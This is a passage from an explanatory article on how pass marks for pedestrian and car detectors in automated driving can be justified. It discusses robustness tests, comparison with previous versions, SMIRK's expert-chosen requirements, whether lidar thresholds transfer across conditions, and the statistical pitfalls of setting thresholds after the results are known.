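Setting the allowed loss to zero is another problem. ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. The upper 95% limit is 1.45 points, so the network failed. But a network whose true loss is zero would also fail this test 95% of the time, because it can pass only by scoring clearly better on disturbed images than on clean ones. ResNet-50 would have passed with an allowed loss of two points, but that allowance would need its own justification.

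The requirement is also relative to the network's own performance. In one of the paper's illustrations, ResNet-50 satisfies the accuracy requirement because it classifies a third of the photographs correctly both before and after a change in brightness. A safety case would also need a minimum accuracy on clean images.

Finally, recognising a car in 0.2 seconds is a different task from driving. A driver watches a pedestrian for longer, sees them move, and can slow down when visibility is poor. Human vision is a sensible source for the disturbance limit, but an automated car that sees as well as a person in fog but doesn't slow down could still be more dangerous than a human driver.

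### The previous version as a benchmark

A developer with a detector already on the road can require the new version to be at least as good as the current one. Betschinske and colleagues list this among the justifications in ISO 21448, under its French name *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). The comparison is easy because both versions can run on the same images. It also avoids many arguments about realism, since artificial haze that is slightly too dense affects the test images for both versions.

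Overall figures can hide differences in which pedestrians each version misses. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 45. If 25 were missed only by the old version and 20 only by the new one, the improvement of five has a standard error of about 6.7 and could easily be chance. The 20 new misses deserve attention whatever the total, because if most of them are children, the new version has a fault that the old one didn't have.

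Small allowances can also add up. If each release is allowed to lose half a point of recall compared with the previous one, ten releases could lose five points. Comparing every release with the same reference version prevents this.

The main objection is that the old version must have been safe enough for the same use. A detector that was acceptable with an attentive driver is a poor benchmark for a car without one. Years of good results in operation would be strong evidence about the old version. But that evidence doesn't automatically extend to the new version because, as Betschinske and colleagues warn, even small software changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably.

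### Expert judgement and the SMIRK requirements

When no calculation or benchmark is available, experts choose the numbers. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) document such choices unusually openly in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, on rural roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks whether it is a pedestrian. If it is, and further checks do not reject the image as unlike the training data, the car brakes.

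| Requirement for the pedestrian recognition component | Rationale |
|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 metres | From an example in AMLAS, then "empirically validated" |
| At most 7% false negatives within 50 metres | Inspired by a 2019 paper by Henriksson and colleagues |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | Inspired by the same paper |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than 20% of the frames | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues' 2020 pedestrian study |
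| Position correct to within 50 centimetres, up to 80 metres | Adapted from the same study |
| At least ten images per second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance |

The four-second limit comes from an earlier system on which SMIRK is modelled, and Borg and colleagues checked it by calculating braking distances. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range. This reasoning and the argument for ten images per second relate the requirement to what the car has to do.

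The 93% threshold has no such basis. Borg and colleagues confirmed it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such checks can show that SMIRK can reach 93%, but not that a system that misses the remaining 7% is safe enough. The number started as an illustration in a guide, and other projects could now cite SMIRK as a precedent for it.

The requirements also differ greatly in strictness. In a sequence of five images, "no more than 20%" allows at most one miss. If the detector missed 7% of frames independently, only about 96% of sequences would meet this condition. For 99% of sequences to meet it, the detector could miss only about 3.3% of frames, and fewer if misses cluster, as they usually do. The sequence requirement is therefore the strictest of the three on missed pedestrians, and a developer who tracked only the 93% figure might overlook it.

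The team's hazard analysis supports a much lower limit for false positives than for missed pedestrians, because a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do nothing if it brakes when no pedestrian is there. The analysis doesn't explain why the false-positive limit is 0.1% rather than 0.01%. To convert that limit into a rate of unnecessary braking, an engineer would also need to know how often the radar reports objects other than pedestrians on a collision course.

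SMIRK's robustness requirements contain no performance figures of their own. The component has to recognise upright pedestrians within 50 metres irrespective of their pose, size and appearance, and perform as required throughout the operating domain. The data must include "different levels of occlusion", but the requirement gives no percentages. A tester could not derive a pass mark for an occlusion test from these requirements.

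Expert judgement worked better for finding omissions. In a formal inspection, reviewers from several organisations studied the requirements individually and then compared their findings in a meeting. They added the requirements on size and appearance. Such an inspection makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing condition, but reviewers cannot use it to determine whether 93% is enough.

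ISO 21448 also lets developers shorten a test drive by using expert knowledge of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Betschinske and colleagues find no accepted method for choosing the prior, and the choice changes the required distance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one event per million kilometres takes 3.0 million kilometres without an event under a flat prior. It takes 1.9 million under Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, although neither prior contains any knowledge about the system. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is a standard method.

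### Does a target met in clear weather hold in rain?

A detector may meet a well-justified pass mark only under the conditions of the test. Patel and Jung examined what happens when conditions change for a car detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detector consists of four networks and rejects a detection if their bounding boxes differ too much or their confidence that a car is there is too low. The target is for at most 1% of accepted detections to be wrong, averaged over frames.

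They chose the rejection threshold in one condition and used it unchanged in another. A statistical test then gave one of three results: the target holds in the second condition, it doesn't hold, or the data are insufficient to tell. The recordings came from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of street scenes. They repeated the test with five random splits to check that the results didn't depend on how they divided the data.

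Counting every frame as independent, they found that thresholds often failed to transfer:

- A threshold based on disagreement about the box, chosen on nuScenes, broke the 1% limit on KITTI in all five splits. Each collection had its own trained detector, so this comparison changed more than the surroundings.
- A change of distance broke the limit in one of five splits on KITTI (from near to far cars) and in three of five on nuScenes (from far to near).
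- Rain didn't demonstrably break the 1% limit. At a looser limit of 10%, which Patel and Jung included for exploration, it did so in at least four of five splits for at least one of the two rejection rules. In one split, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain.

AUROC, a common measure of how well the networks' uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, was slightly higher in rainy scenes than in clear ones (0.856 versus 0.844). The rainy scenes contained more wrong detections, and these were spread differently over the frames, but neither difference affects AUROC, so it did not reveal them. Rain may not have caused these differences, because the rainy and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic.

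The transferred thresholds that met the 1% target each accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The target covers only wrong detections, so a detector can meet it by rejecting nearly everything. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects. For pedestrian detection, the second target would be more important than the first.

Whole recordings should count as the independent units. Of 240 results, 168 were conclusive with frames as the units, but only five were conclusive with recordings as the units. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, fewer than the 299 needed even if no detection is wrong. Each part of the data had between nine and 12 rainy scenes. Twelve scenes with no wrong detections could show only that the share of wrong detections is below about 26%, at the confidence level used for testing.

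The study gives good reason not to assume that targets transfer, but it doesn't prove that they fail to. Its detectors were also far from ready for a product, and the one for nuScenes found only 40% of the annotated cars. A safety case that claims a miss rate below 1% both by day and by night needs at least 299 encounters in each condition.

Patel and Jung add that a developer whose argument relies on several results must divide the permitted error probability among them. With five conditions, each needs 99% confidence instead of 95%, which takes 459 encounters per condition instead of 299. The correction is necessary if the developer keeps whichever conditions pass and removes the others from the operational design domain. If all five conditions are unsafe and each has a 5% error probability, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. If the whole claim fails unless all five conditions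 pass, 95% confidence in each is enough, because a false claim can succeed only if every unsafe condition passes by chance.

### What heatmap scores and ablation ranks lack

None of these methods directly yields a pass mark for an occlusion heatmap. A developer might require that 80% of the hot positions lie on the pedestrian, but this percentage changes with the patch size and the score threshold $\rho$. It also has no corresponding traffic statistic, because a hot position isn't an event on the road.

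Ablation ranks are even less directly related to risk, because some feature map ranks first in every network, safe or dangerous. The loss in recall that determines the rank is more informative, but it describes a network with a part missing. In the car, only a hardware fault can have a comparable effect, and the chip's fault rate then links the loss in recall to risk.

For other claims, the engineer has to get from the internal dependence to a situation in traffic. ISO 21448 contains a suitable formula, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as a way to shorten tests:

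$$E[HB]=P(HB\mid\text{trigger})\cdot E[\text{trigger}]$$

The rate of hazardous behaviour is the probability of that behaviour in a triggering situation, multiplied by how often the situation arises. Suppose heatmaps suggest that a detector depends on people's heads. The trigger is then an encounter with a pedestrian whose head is hidden, and the hazardous behaviour is a miss. Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

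| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable collisions from this cause | 1 per 10 million km |
| Encounters with a hidden head | 1 per 2,000 km |
| Share of misses that lead to a collision | 1 in 20 |
| Permitted miss rate in such encounters | 0.4% |

The pass mark is a miss rate of 0.4%. To demonstrate it with 95% confidence, an engineer would need 748 independent encounters with hidden heads and no misses. The heatmap helped the engineer choose the condition but isn't used in the calculation. The frequency of hidden heads is also an estimate. If the engineer is 97.5% confident in each of the upper limits on the frequency and the miss rate, they can be at least 95% confident in the product of those limits.

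A developer could also try to calibrate the heatmap score by training perhaps 30 detectors with different data and settings, then comparing each one's score with its measured miss rate for hidden heads. If the score predicted the miss rate well, including for detectors left out of the calibration, it could serve as a quick check after each update. A new type of network would require a new calibration.

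Until then, engineers can still use a limit on a heatmap score or an ablation loss to decide when to investigate, for instance when covering the head prevents detection in more than 10% of images. If the limit is too lenient, they may overlook a fault, so the direct tests must not depend on the limit.

### Pass marks chosen after the result

A pass mark loses much of its value if the developer sets it after seeing the result. An engineer who sees recall fall by six points in haze can usually find a reason to accept a fall of seven. The disturbance limit is open to the same bias, because if a detector copes with haze up to a setting of 0.5, it is tempting to define "moderate" haze as 0.5.

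Extending a failed test is a less obvious version of the same problem. A detector that misses exactly 1% of encounters should fail, but it has a 5.0% chance of passing the 299-encounter test. If it fails, the developer might extend the test to 473 encounters and allow one miss, then, if it fails again, to 628 and allow two. Each test is valid on its own, but together they give the detector three chances, so its probability of passing rises to 7.6% with the first extension and 9.3% with the second.

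Sequential tests allow such extensions because their limits account for repeated looks at the data. Betschinske and colleagues discuss the best-known one, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which lets a developer continue after a failure instead of starting again. It rarely reduces the minimum distance. At 99% confidence, it would do so only if the developer accepted a roughly 92% or higher chance of rejecting a system that is better than required. Some statisticians consider early stopping harmless in Bayesian tests, but Betschinske and colleagues note that a guarantee about how often unsafe systems pass still depends on the stopping rule.

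The simplest protection is to record the plan before the test. Patel and Jung fixed their limits, conditions and error probability in advance and stored them with a date in version control, along with their predictions and the results that would refute them. They say that they added the analysis by whole recordings later, so readers can judge it as an unplanned analysis. A developer could record the haze setting, the allowed loss, the number of encounters and the stopping rule in the same way.

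Engineers can still learn from unexpected results. If they respond to a failure by restricting the car to lighter haze, the car must be able to detect when the haze is too dense. They also need to test the new limit on fresh recordings, because they used the old ones to choose it.
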